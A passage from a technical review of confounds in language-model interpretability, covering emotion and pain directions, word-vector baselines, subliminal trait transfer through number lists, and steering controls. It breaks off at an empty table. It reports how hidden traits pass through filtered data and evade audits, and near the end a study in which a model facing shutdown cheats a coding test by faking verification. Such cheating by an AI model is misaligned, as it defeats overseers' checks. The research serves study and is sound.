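v′ = (2, 3) − 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 0)

The confound is gone. Now suppose the stories already match in sentence length, so v = (2, 0), but the neutral dialogues range from hurried requests in short sentences to leisurely chats in long ones. Calmness and sentence length then rise together in the neutral text, and its main component might be u = (0.6, 0.8). This gives v · u = 1.2 and

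v′ = (2, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96)

The projection has removed about a third of the calmness component and added a sentence-length component. The direction's cosine with the calmness axis falls from 1 to 0.8, and if two texts are equally calm, the one with longer sentences now scores lower.

The result therefore depends on what varies in the neutral text. Neutral dialogues contain little emotional vocabulary, and it hardly varies there, so the projection is poorly suited to removing this vocabulary, which is the main confound that the story design leaves.

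Projecting out the main components of neutral text can still help a great deal with other problems. Khan and colleagues computed vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, using GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels. Averaged over all layers and emotions, the projection raised the AUROC on held-out comments from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. At the layers they chose for further tests, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text, so any threshold from 30% to 70% would have removed the same one direction. Such a dominant component probably reflects a few coordinates with very large values rather than a style of writing.

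The improvement disappeared when Khan and colleagues trained a classifier on all eight emotion scores to predict whether a tweet or a film review was positive. In all four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points lower with the cleaned vectors than with the raw ones. If the raw scores share one dominant component, a trained classifier can learn weights that cancel it, so the projection doesn't help. The small losses may mean the projection also discards some information about sentiment, a risk Khan and colleagues mention.

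### What the replications found

Researchers usually check emotion vectors against human ratings. They run PCA on the 171 vectors and correlate the first component with ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second with ratings of arousal (how activated a person feels).

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the full recipe on the base model Gemma-2-27B with 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller version with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote a set of stories, and each model then processed both sets.

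| Model under study | Author of the stories | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The first two rows use one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the last four give the best layer for each correlation, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Valence replicates well everywhere, but arousal depends heavily on the source of the stories. In both of the smaller models, the arousal correlation at least roughly doubled when the stories came from Gemma-4-E4B. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the text. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's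 stories contain more cues to arousal, but they haven't analysed the wording.

Hollowell offers a first estimate of how much of a direction comes from words alone. In the token embeddings of Gemma-2-27B, before any layer has added context, the valence correlation was already 0.48, and similar emotions were close together. The arousal correlation was only 0.18, so context seems to matter more for arousal than for valence. However, Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions.

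Hollowell also tested the emotion vectors on ordinary documents instead of stories. At least 52% of the vectors had their highest score on a token that expresses no concept by itself. Even in documents that contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that name only 6.1% of the time, so the vectors aren't simple detectors of their own names. But a peak on a token such as a punctuation mark is hard to interpret. It could be an artefact, or the model could be storing a summary of the preceding text at that position, as earlier research found for sentiment.

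Hollowell also found that vectors with a high cosine similarity tend to be active on the same tokens of natural text. Across all pairs of emotions, cosine similarity and co-activation had a correlation of 0.907. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any activation scores similarly on two similar vectors. If activations spread equally in all directions, the two measures would agree perfectly whatever the vectors represented.

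### Emotions from static word vectors

A stricter test is to apply the recipe without a language model. Barenholtz did this with three sets of static word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. Each set gives every word one list of 300 numbers, learned from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. "Sharp" therefore has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". A story's vector is the plain average of its words' vectors, so "the dog frightened the boy" and "the boy frightened the dog" have the same vector.

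Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used stories from an independent replication, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated texts from the same prompt for 12 emotions and 100 topics. A filter removed 493 of the 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion, so telling the model not to name emotions is not enough by itself. The remaining texts were 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues.

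The remaining steps were nearly the same as in the original. Barenholtz took the mean difference for each emotion and projected out the 8 to 12 components that explained half the variance of the neutral dialogues, but averaged over every word instead of starting at the 50th token. Barenholtz then tested the directions on 188 stories about 25 topics not used to compute them.

Barenholtz built a second direction for each emotion without stories, by taking the static vector for the emotion's name and subtracting the average vector of the other 11 names.

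| Word vectors | Built from stories: AUROC | Built from stories: correct emotion out of 12 | Built from the name: AUROC | Built from the name: correct emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 41.5% | 0.752 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 48.4% | 0.779 | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.876 | 51.1% | 0.802 | 31.4% |

Averaging the vectors of a story's words is enough to detect its emotion fairly well, compared with 8.3% accuracy for guessing and 11.2% for always choosing the most common emotion. The vector for the emotion's name can account for much of this accuracy even though the name is missing from the story, because words associated with an emotion have vectors similar to that of its name.

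Writers who have to avoid a word may use closely associated words more, which would make these stories unusually easy to classify. Barenholtz therefore repeated the test on GoEmotions, a set of comments written without that restriction. The average AUROC across 27 emotions was 0.79 to 0.82. Barenholtz then removed every comment, in both training and test data, that contained any of 244 emotion words, including synonyms and related forms. This removed about a quarter of the comments, but the average AUROC fell only to between 0.78 and 0.81.

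We can't tell from these results how much a language model adds for emotions, because Barenholtz had no language-model scores on the same stories. Khan and colleagues got an AUROC of nearly 0.9 on GoEmotions with Qwen2.5, but they used eight emotions and only comments with a single label, which is probably an easier task.

### The pain axis

For pain, language-model scores are available for the same sentences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in 2026 that 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters have a direction that separates descriptions of pain from other descriptions. A typical pain sentence is "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and a typical control is "The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:". The main set has 100 sentences about five kinds of pain, including social and psychological pain, and 100 controls about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, neutral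 situations and painless sensations. A second set follows stricter templates.

The pain direction is the average activation over pain sentences minus the average over controls. It uses the same projection as the emotion vectors, except that U comes from the controls instead of neutral text. Barenholtz rebuilt the direction from static vectors. The table gives AUROCs on held-out sentences.

| Method | Main set | Templated set | Pain against intense positive experiences | Pain against everyday statements |
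|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword counts | 0.727 | 0.669 | not tested | not tested |
| GloVe | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.664 | 0.815 |
| Word2Vec | 0.867 | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.857 |
| fastText | 0.878 | 0.785 | 0.712 | 0.883 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 | separates in every model | separates in every model |

The static vectors close about half of the gap on the main set without using any context. The independent review that produced the keyword counts was therefore premature in concluding from their low scores that the separation isn't lexical. The language models still do better, although their scores come from the best of many layers. Their lead is clearest on intense positive experiences, which the static vectors often fail to separate from pain.

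One of the original controls uses injuries that the text describes as painless. Both the language models and the static vectors place these sentences well below the pain sentences, even though the distinction seems to require understanding. On a scale where pain sentences average about +0.7 and controls about −0.7, they scored between −0.4 and +0.3 in the language models and between −0.07 and −0.67 with the static vectors. Words that signal the absence of pain may be enough to shift a sentence's average.

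The original evidence that the direction is specific to pain also depended on the choice of baseline. The pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, but the controls included both, so subtracting the controls' average removed much of what pain shares with them. When Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Static vectors show the same pattern, so the choice of baseline can make even a plain average of words look specific to pain.

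### What a high baseline score proves

If static vectors do well on a test, word choice is enough to pass it, so a similar score from a language model's direction is no evidence that the direction tracks anything more. Static vectors did well even with the usual safeguards of held-out topics, a ban on the emotion's name and a comparison with keyword counts.

A high baseline doesn't prove that the model's direction relies on word choice alone. Two methods can get the same texts right for different reasons, and the model may have combined the words into a judgement about the character that happens to agree with the average of those words. Barenholtz makes the same point about pain and emotion, and leaves open whether language models have stronger kinds of internal states.

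As with praise words and flattery, word choice isn't always a confound. An insult is part of what makes a reply hostile, so removing every word associated with hostility would leave little hostility to study. Static vectors take only a text's words as input, but they contain a good deal of meaning as well as surface token statistics, because they summarise how people use those words across billions of others. The keyword counts are closer to a pure surface baseline, and they did much worse on pain.

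If a direction is only used to flag hostile messages, a high score from a word-statistics baseline mostly suggests that a simpler tool might be enough. The same score is a serious problem for the claim that a model represents its own hostility, because a story about an angry stranger contains the same vocabulary. Shuffling the labels wouldn't expose this problem, since it also breaks the link between labels and words.

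A direction may still reflect word statistics when the baseline score is low. Averages of static word vectors ignore word order and context, so Barenholtz treats their scores as a lower bound on what word associations can achieve. Even number sequences with no meaningful words can carry statistical traces of a trait.

The most informative texts keep the words fixed and change the meaning. In the dog and boy example, any score based on average word vectors is the same for both sentences, so a direction that tracks the boy's fear has to use word order. For sycophancy, the researcher can put the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", after a true claim and after a false one, so that a static baseline computed on the reply alone is exactly at chance. The false and true denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues compared come close to this design. Sofroniew and colleagues also use scenarios that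 change one quantity and almost none of the wording. Barenholtz names these scenarios, along with steering, as the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

When such texts are hard to write, a researcher can subtract the part of the activations that static vectors predict. Let S contain the average word vector for each text and A the corresponding activations. The researcher fits a linear map B from S to A on training texts and keeps the remainder:

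A = SB + (A − SB)

Barenholtz tried this on place names, predicting latitude and longitude rather than estimating a behaviour direction. In Llama-2-7B, a probe on the full activations explained 88% of the variance in both coordinates. After the subtraction, it explained 27% to 39%, although the subtraction removed at most a third of the variance in the activations. Removing the same amount along random directions made almost no difference.

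If a sycophancy direction still worked on the remainder, it would have to use information that a linear function of the average word vector doesn't supply. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the subtraction also removes any meaning that correlates with word choice.

### Changing the order, the statistics or the name

Other controls preserve different properties of the text. Most of the published examples below measure something other than a behaviour direction, so they show how to run the control but not what result a behaviour direction would give.

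| Control | What it keeps | What it removes or equalises | Readout in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing trait words | Related vocabulary and word order | The trait's name and synonyms | Emotion direction |
| Shuffling all tokens | Which tokens occur, how often, and length | Word order | Not a behaviour direction: covariance between token positions |
| Shuffling blocks of four tokens | The same, plus order within each block | Order across blocks | Not a behaviour direction: covariance between token positions |
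| Balancing statistics | The wording of each remaining text | Differences in entropy or activation size | Not a behaviour direction: when the model learned a name |
| Inventing a name for the trait | The description or examples of the trait | Associations of the usual name | Not a behaviour direction: the model's choices |

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, used both kinds of shuffling on 3,200 responses by three models. Eliasof measured how strongly the activations of the answer tokens vary together with those of the text before the answer, and how much this link grows between a compressed middle layer and the last layer. The link grew by 0.228 more for the original text than for fully shuffled text (95% confidence interval 0.111 to 0.322), and by 0.120 more than for text shuffled in intact blocks of four tokens (0.051 to 0.173). The smaller second difference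 suggests that short phrases explain part of the effect of order, although the intervals overlap.

To apply this to sycophancy, a researcher would shuffle the words within each sycophantic and frank reply, run the shuffled replies through the model and project the activations onto the original direction. If the direction still separated the two sets, that would show it doesn't need word order to do so. If it didn't, the direction may have depended on order, or the scrambled text may be so unexpected that the activations are no longer comparable, since G. and Lindsey found that activations track surprise. Static vectors avoid this problem because shuffling whole words leaves their average unchanged.

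Surprise and confidence can also be confounds in ordinary text, and balancing addresses them without any editing. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in stages on facts about people with made-up names. A probe could distinguish between names from the earliest and latest stages with over 90% accuracy. The probe might have detected that the model was more confident about recent names, or that their activations were larger.

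They tested this in a model with two training stages. For each example they computed six statistics of the activation, such as its length and largest value, and divided each statistic's range into bins. They then kept equal numbers of early and late names in every combination of bins. For instance, if a combination contained 30 early names and 10 late ones, they would keep 10 of each. They did the same separately for seven statistics of the model's output scores, including entropy.

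Six statistics with 15 bins each give 15⁶, or about 11.4 million, combinations, but there are only 12,800 training examples. Many examples therefore probably have no match and drop out, which would weaken any probe. To allow for this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared each balanced probe with one trained on a random subset of the same size. Balancing the activation statistics hurt the probe more than random removal at only two of the last ten token positions, and balancing the output statistics did so at the same two. Balancing measures based on longer sampled continuations lowered performance by several percentage points at most positions but left most of the signal.

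The result rules out the balanced statistics as a full explanation, but not combinations of activation and output statistics, which were balanced separately. The method would suit a cruelty direction estimated from replies replayed without the eliciting prompt, where cruel replies may differ from kind ones mainly in how unexpected they are. It wouldn't control for vocabulary, because replies with equal entropy can still use very different words.

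Researchers can control for the associations of a trait's label by replacing it with an invented name. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* that when a prompt describes a user as risk-seeking, models also tend to choose bolder designs for that user, such as a vivid phone case. The word "risk-seeking" alone could cause this, so they replaced it with "DAX-7" and explained the new name only through past choices, such as preferring variable outcomes to stable ones. The effect on unrelated choices persisted, so it doesn't depend on the usual name.

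Ren and colleagues also wrote a version stating that DAX-7 has no known bearing on taste, and a control in which the name is an arbitrary participant code. This control tests whether a strange label affects the choices by itself. None of these versions removes the associations of the words that describe the trait. "Uncertain", "variable" and "upside" may suggest boldness almost as strongly as "risk-seeking" does.

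The same substitution would be useful for persona vectors, because that method starts from a trait's name. A researcher could replace "evil" in the system prompts with an invented name and a list of examples of harmful conduct, then compare the new vector with the old one. A high cosine similarity would mean that the word "evil" contributed little to the direction. A low one could mean that the word contributed a lot, or that the examples describe a narrower kind of evil than the word does.

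## How can text without a trait carry its direction?

Removing every word that reveals a trait from a set of texts may still leave the trait in them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on those lists. The student came to prefer owls, though it had never received the instruction and its training data contained only numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

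Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). They discarded answers in the wrong format and had another model flag any list with a possible reference to cats, such as a 9 for nine lives or the character codes that spell "cat". The students named the cat as their favourite animal 2.0% of the time before training and 67.7% after.

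Removing trait words, as in the emotion studies, would leave these lists unchanged because they contain no words. So when a direction still works after trait words are removed, the remaining text may contain traces of the trait that readers can't see.

### Teacher and student vectors

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with two vectors. Both use the reference model, which is the original model that the teacher and student start from:

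v(teacher) = average over x of [h_reference(trait prompt, x) − h_reference(neutral prompt, x)]

v(student) = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_reference(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a request to continue a list, and h is the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The teacher vector is the change in h when one model's system prompt is changed. The student vector is the difference in h between two models given identical text. Neither calculation includes the numbers that the teacher wrote, so an excess of some digit in them can't affect either vector directly. If the two vectors align, training on the lists probably passed the direction to the student.

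To test this, the researchers measured the student's shift after n training steps, Δhₙ, and its cosine similarity with the teacher vector, cos(v(teacher), Δhₙ), averaged over the layers. The cosine rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps. For control students trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1, so learning to continue number lists doesn't by itself produce the alignment.

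The control does not show whether the student learned anything specific to cats, because every trait prompt asks the model to love something. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that 77% to 95% of the reproducible effect of such prompts was shared by all the traits they studied. Prompts about loving, hating or merely thinking about an animal had similar effects. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over traits from each kind of vector. The cosine similarity between teacher and student vectors was still high for the same trait and mostly near zero for different traits.

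### Adding and removing the vectors

Four further tests examined whether the vectors cause the transfer.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher vector enough? | Steer the reference model with it, without a trait prompt, and train a student on the lists | The student shows the trait far more often than the reference model |
| Is the teacher vector needed? | Ablate it while the prompted teacher writes the lists | The student learns almost nothing |
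| Is the student vector enough? | Add it to the reference model, without any training | The trait appears much more often |
| Is the student vector needed? | Undo the student's change along it | More than half of the preference disappears |

In the last test, simply removing the component along the vector could have produced activations unlike any the model normally has. The researchers instead replaced it with the reference model's component. With u for the vector scaled to length 1:

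h′ = h_student − (h_student · u)u + (h_reference · u)u

This undoes the change that training made along u and leaves everything else the student learned.

The second test is the most convincing because it intervenes only on the teacher, and the student then trains normally. The tests don't show that one fixed vector explains everything, since the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each test. For Qwen, adding the student vector also didn't fully reproduce the preference for cats.

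Training may pass the vector on because the vector makes the teacher's numbers easier to predict. Without a cat prompt, the reference model had an average loss of 0.727 per token on the cat teacher's lists. Adding the teacher vector lowered the loss to 0.682. This reduction was about 32% of the reduction from the cat prompt.

### Vectors without a visible effect

If the student imitates whatever shifted the teacher's activations, even a vector with no meaning should transfer. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, which don't correspond to a trait, and trained students on the teachers' number lists. The students' activations moved towards the random vectors, with a cosine above 0.5 within 1,000 steps, and the students predicted steered lists better than the reference model did. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which had steered the teacher only weakly, also transferred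 to the student without changing its style much.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) give further evidence in *Subliminal Steering* that the student copies the vector itself. When they steered later layers of the teacher, the strongest alignment in the student also moved to later layers. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student generally shifted in the opposite direction.

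This account predicts that an animal preference will transfer only if its teacher vector can steer the reference model. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen and found a correlation of 0.75 between steering success and the strength of the student's preference. Both steering and transfer failed for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Steering worked for peacocks, but the student hadn't learned the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten.

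The same account explains why transfer usually needs a shared base model. A steering vector changes a model's output partly through its meaning and partly through accidental links in that model's weights. Filtering removes the first kind of change from the lists but leaves the second, which should help only a model with similar weights. To test this, Blank and colleagues took vectors for ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B and measured

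(loss without steering − loss with steering) / loss without steering

on lists by each model. The vectors reliably helped a model predict its own lists, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's. Students trained on the other model's lists didn't pick up the trait either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea of accidental links. Adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made the transfer stronger.

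### When does the transfer fail?

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only under two conditions. One was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The other was an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the training step separately for each parameter. The training signal along the teacher vector is consistent but small, and they argue that a few parameters with very large gradients outweigh it under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found no transfer when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, transfer was strongest at a medium rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in the correction.

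Both conditions now look like matters of data and tuning. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer with full fine-tuning and with SGD by steering the teacher instead of prompting it. Feng, Springer and colleagues returned to prompted teachers in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) and tuned the learning rate for each rank. Transfer then no longer peaked at medium ranks and was strongest at the lowest ones. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. SGD transferred it with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models, so a shared base may not be necessary.

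Changing the system prompt between training and testing can also hide the effect. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same default system prompt as training, but in 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. An auditor who tests a student without the system prompt used in training could therefore miss most of what it learned.

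Nor does a student's failure to learn a trait prove that the data are clean. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the loss on lists that a model wrote under a prompt s*, when the same model predicts them under another prompt s:

L(s) = average entropy of p(· | s*) + average KL(p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s))

The KL term measures how far the two sets of predictions differ and is zero only when they are the same, so with enough data, no prompt can predict the lists better than the original. Hu and colleagues searched for the best prompt by optimising a set of vectors in place of the prompt, then asking the model to put the vectors into words. In 18 of 20 runs on Qwen's lists, the recovered prompt named the animal. The method also worked with Llama models whose students had barely changed.

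### Which numbers carry the trait?

Token entanglement is one proposed answer. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its activations have only a few thousand dimensions, so the output vectors of unrelated tokens can't all be at right angles. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, argue that making "owl" more likely therefore also makes certain numbers, such as "087", more likely, and vice versa.

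Suppose a model has two-dimensional output vectors (1, 0) for "owl", (0.2, 1) for "087" and (−0.2, 1) for "512", and scores each token by its dot product with the activation. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the score of "owl" by 1 and that of "087" by 0.2, and lowers that of "512" by 0.2. This makes "087" about 1.5 times as likely relative to "512" as before (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). A student trained on the resulting lists has to learn to favour "087" over "512" in the same way. The most direct change to its activation is along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, (0.4, 0), which points in the owl direction. A model with different output vectors would learn something else from the same lists.

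Zur and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training lists than in other animals' lists. But the LessWrong post *was it owl a dream 1*, which covers one night's work, reports that an animal prompt tends to shift the scores of all number tokens by similar amounts. Whichever numbers rise most will then look entangled, so they may be less special than they seem.

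Schrodi and colleagues proposed that divergence tokens carry the signal instead. At most positions in a list, teachers with different preferences would write the same next token. At a few positions, several tokens are about equally likely, and a teacher's preference determines which one it writes. Experiments on both proposals narrow down where the signal can be.

| Experiment | Result | What it rules out |
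|---|---|---|
| Zur and colleagues let the teacher write only tokens with a probability above 5% | Success with owls fell from 60% to about 28% | That rare tokens carry the whole signal |
| Schrodi and colleagues left out entangled tokens | The trait still transferred | That transfer needs entangled tokens |
| Kim and Choi trained only on the 12% of tokens where two teachers diverged | Transfer was 1.17 times the usual amount | That the student needs the rest of the list |
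| Kim and Choi excluded those tokens from training | Transfer fell to 0.14 times the usual amount | That the other 88% of tokens carry most of the signal |

Divergence tokens therefore better explain where the signal lies, but they don't explain why choosing one number over another should teach a love of owls. The steering-vector account does explain this, and the two accounts are compatible. In the example, the choice between "087" and "512" is a divergence token, and the student learns the shift along (1, 0) from it. Entanglement may account for some of these choices.

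### The balloon effect

If a few tokens carry the trait, a developer might try to ban them. Kim and Choi tested such bans on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with 16 traits, eight animals and eight emotions. The teachers wrote in six formats without words: three-digit numbers, punctuation, mathematical operators, hexadecimal digits, DNA-like strings and one-line code. Each teacher's control was the same model with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", answering the same requests under the same bans.

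The researchers counted how often each character appeared at each position in an item, for example an 8 as the second digit. They split the requests in half, giving 12,288 answers per teacher in each half. They selected the three characters that the trait teacher overproduced most compared with its control in the first half. They considered a character over-represented if the excess also appeared in the second half, with a z-score of at least 3 and a difference of at least τ.

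The threshold τ is needed because, with this many answers, even two neutral system prompts produce significant differences in how often 8 to 40 characters appear. Kim and Choi took the largest difference for each of ten neutral prompts and set τ to twice the median. In Qwen, τ was 0.50 percentage points for numbers and 5.83 for code, where answers already differ a great deal between neutral prompts. The same precaution would suit any comparison of word or token counts between large sets of texts.

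Kim and Choi then banned the over-represented character for both teachers, generated new answers and repeated the count. A teacher told to love slugs first overproduced 8 as the second digit. When that was banned, it overproduced 3 as the third digit, and when that was banned too, 8 as the third digit. After the third ban, no character crossed the threshold. Of the 192 combinations of model, trait and format, 131 had an over-represented character at the start, and in 102 of these a new one appeared after the first ban. None appeared in 24 runs that compared two neutral prompts. They call the trait's shift from one character to another the balloon effect, because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another.

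Some of the new characters reflect a general response to trait prompts. To isolate the part specific to each trait, the researchers applied the same ban to all eight animal teachers in Qwen and checked whether each teacher's pattern in one half of the data best matched its own pattern in the other half. It did in 45 of 48 cases, compared with 6 expected by chance.

When every digit was banned, some teachers wrote the trait's name instead. The snail teacher's lists contained "snail", then fragments beginning with "sna" once the name was banned, then two-letter fragments once those were banned too. The digit ban is a stress test, since a model can't write a list of numbers without digits. The result also depends on how the teacher got its trait. Teachers fine-tuned to prefer an animal had no characters over-represented above their higher thresholds. Under the digit ban, their lists also contained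 the animal's name, but no further traces appeared after the name's first fragment was banned.

Kim and Choi also replayed the answers from each stage under the trait prompt, the neutral prompt and another trait's prompt. The trait-specific direction barely changed as more bans were added. In Qwen, its lowest cosine with the original direction was typically 0.977. The trait prompt stayed in the context of every replay, which makes this stability less surprising.

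Transfer to students didn't track the visible statistics of the teachers' lists. Teachers told to love large, fast animals wrote larger numbers, so the lists did contain a clue with a recognisable meaning. Equalising the average first digit between the raven and snail teachers removed that clue but caused no detectable drop in transfer. Banning 14 characters cut transfer to 26% of its usual level, although the teachers' character frequencies still differed 81% as much as before. These student results come from one pair of animals in one model. Even without a ban, training on the raven teacher's lists instead of the snail teacher's changed the odds of "raven" against "snail" by only about 2%.

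### Confound or carrier?

Whether digit frequencies are a confound depends on what the direction is supposed to represent. Suppose a researcher takes number lists from an owl-loving teacher and a neutral one, runs them through a model without the teachers' system prompts, and computes the difference in mean activations. If the direction is supposed to represent a fondness for owls, the digit frequencies are a confound.

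The teacher's choice of digits carries the preference to the student, which has nothing else to learn from. If a researcher wants to predict what the student will learn, matching the two sets of lists on every token statistic would remove the cause of the behaviour. A more useful control keeps the lists the same and trains a student from a different base model. If the preference appears only in the student that shares the teacher's base, the effect depends on how the digits interact with those weights. For the same reason, anyone who uses a direction to rank training data should compute the scores with the model that will be trained on it. A classifier that counts digits could detect that the two sets differ, but it couldn't predict that the difference would make a particular model prefer owls.

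## What does steering prove about a direction?

Steering and ablation test whether a direction affects a behaviour, which a high AUROC can't show. But a vector that changes a behaviour can still represent much more than that behaviour.

### What a change in behaviour leaves open

Let y measure how strongly a behaviour shows in the output. For a small steering strength α, adding w has approximately this effect:

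change in y ≈ α (g · w)

Here g is the gradient of y, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises y fastest. If g = (1, 0) in the earlier example, with one axis for sycophancy and one for length, then only the first axis affects sycophancy. The confounded vector (2, 3), the clean vector (2, 0) and the vector (2, −5), which also makes replies shorter, all raise sycophancy by 2α. A sycophancy score can't distinguish these three vectors, but a measure of reply length can.

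Ablation has the same limitation, since it removes everything that lies along w. Large interventions can also change behaviour just by disrupting the model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied unfinished sentences that mention one name twice and another once. In a typical one, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, small Pythia models prefer "John", the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, the researchers replaced the activations at the second "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there. The correct name's score rose by 0.953 relative to the repeated name's, enough to reverse the average preference.

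Replacing the original activations with random vectors of equal length raised the score by 0.920. Almost all of the improvement from substituting activations from a sentence without repetition therefore came from removing the original activations, and very little came from the information in their replacements.

### Five null directions

A null direction is a vector that should have no link to the behaviour. The researcher adds it at the same layer and strength as the vector being tested and compares the effects.

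| Null direction | How to get it | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Draw each coordinate at random, then rescale | Any push of this size changes the behaviour |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the texts to the two sets at random and recompute the direction | The texts and the formula produce the effect whatever the labels |
| Permuted coordinates | Rearrange the numbers in w | A few very large numbers produce the effect, wherever they stand |
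| Reversed vector | Use −w | The push damages the model whichever way it points |
| Orthogonal vector | Remove a random vector's component along w | The random vector works because it overlaps with w |

Giving the control vector the same length as the tested direction matters most when the control comes from shuffled labels. If each set has n texts and the activations have covariance matrix Σ, the shuffled difference in means has an expected squared length of 2 tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the coordinates' variances. With 100 texts per set, the shuffled vector's length is about 0.14 times the typical distance between an activation and the average. Without rescaling, it could fail to steer just because it is short.

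Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a steering formula that avoids this problem:

h′ = h + cμ w/‖w‖

Here μ is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer, so c sets the size of the push as a fraction of that average.

Shuffled labels are usually a stricter control than random vectors. A shuffled direction is computed from real activations, so it tends to point along directions in which activations vary most, while a random vector is spread across all coordinates, including ones the model may hardly use. The orthogonal control adds little to the random one. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and w has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so removing the component along w leaves the random vector almost unchanged.

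A direction that reflects length can outperform all of these controls, because none of them isolates length. Testing for this confound requires steering at the same strength with a length direction, such as the difference in activations between long and short frank replies.

### When a random direction changes the behaviour

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story a model was writing. One probe predicted social events, which change the relations between characters. They turned this probe into a steering direction and had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct write 100 stories in each condition. Another model labelled the events without information about each story's condition.

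Adding the direction at a strength of 16 times the projection's usual spread raised the average share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. Doubling the strength increased these changes to +26.1 and −32.7 points.

A single random direction, orthogonal to the probe's and equal in length, lowered the share by 6.6 points at the lower strength (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 11.2) and by 7.8 at the higher one (2.7 to 12.9). So about a quarter of the drop from subtracting the real direction might come from steering with any direction of that length. At the lower strength, adding the real direction raised the share by 23.7 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.8, compared with steering along the random direction. The real direction still clearly has an effect, but one random direction can't show how much such effects vary, and another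 might have lowered the share by 15 points or not at all.

Comparing the two signs helps to separate a directional effect from general disruption. Let y₊, y₋ and y₀ be the results of adding the vector, subtracting it and leaving the model alone:

reversing part = (y₊ − y₋)/2
common part = (y₊ + y₋)/2 − y₀

The table applies this to Jung and colleagues' results and to a one-person project on cheating, the LessWrong post *Emotion steering moves cheat*. In that project, Gemma-2-2B has failed a coding task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat by setting a variable that marks its solution as verified or, in another version, by copying a stored answer. The author steered the model with a vector for calm and confidence.

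| Test | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Reversing part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
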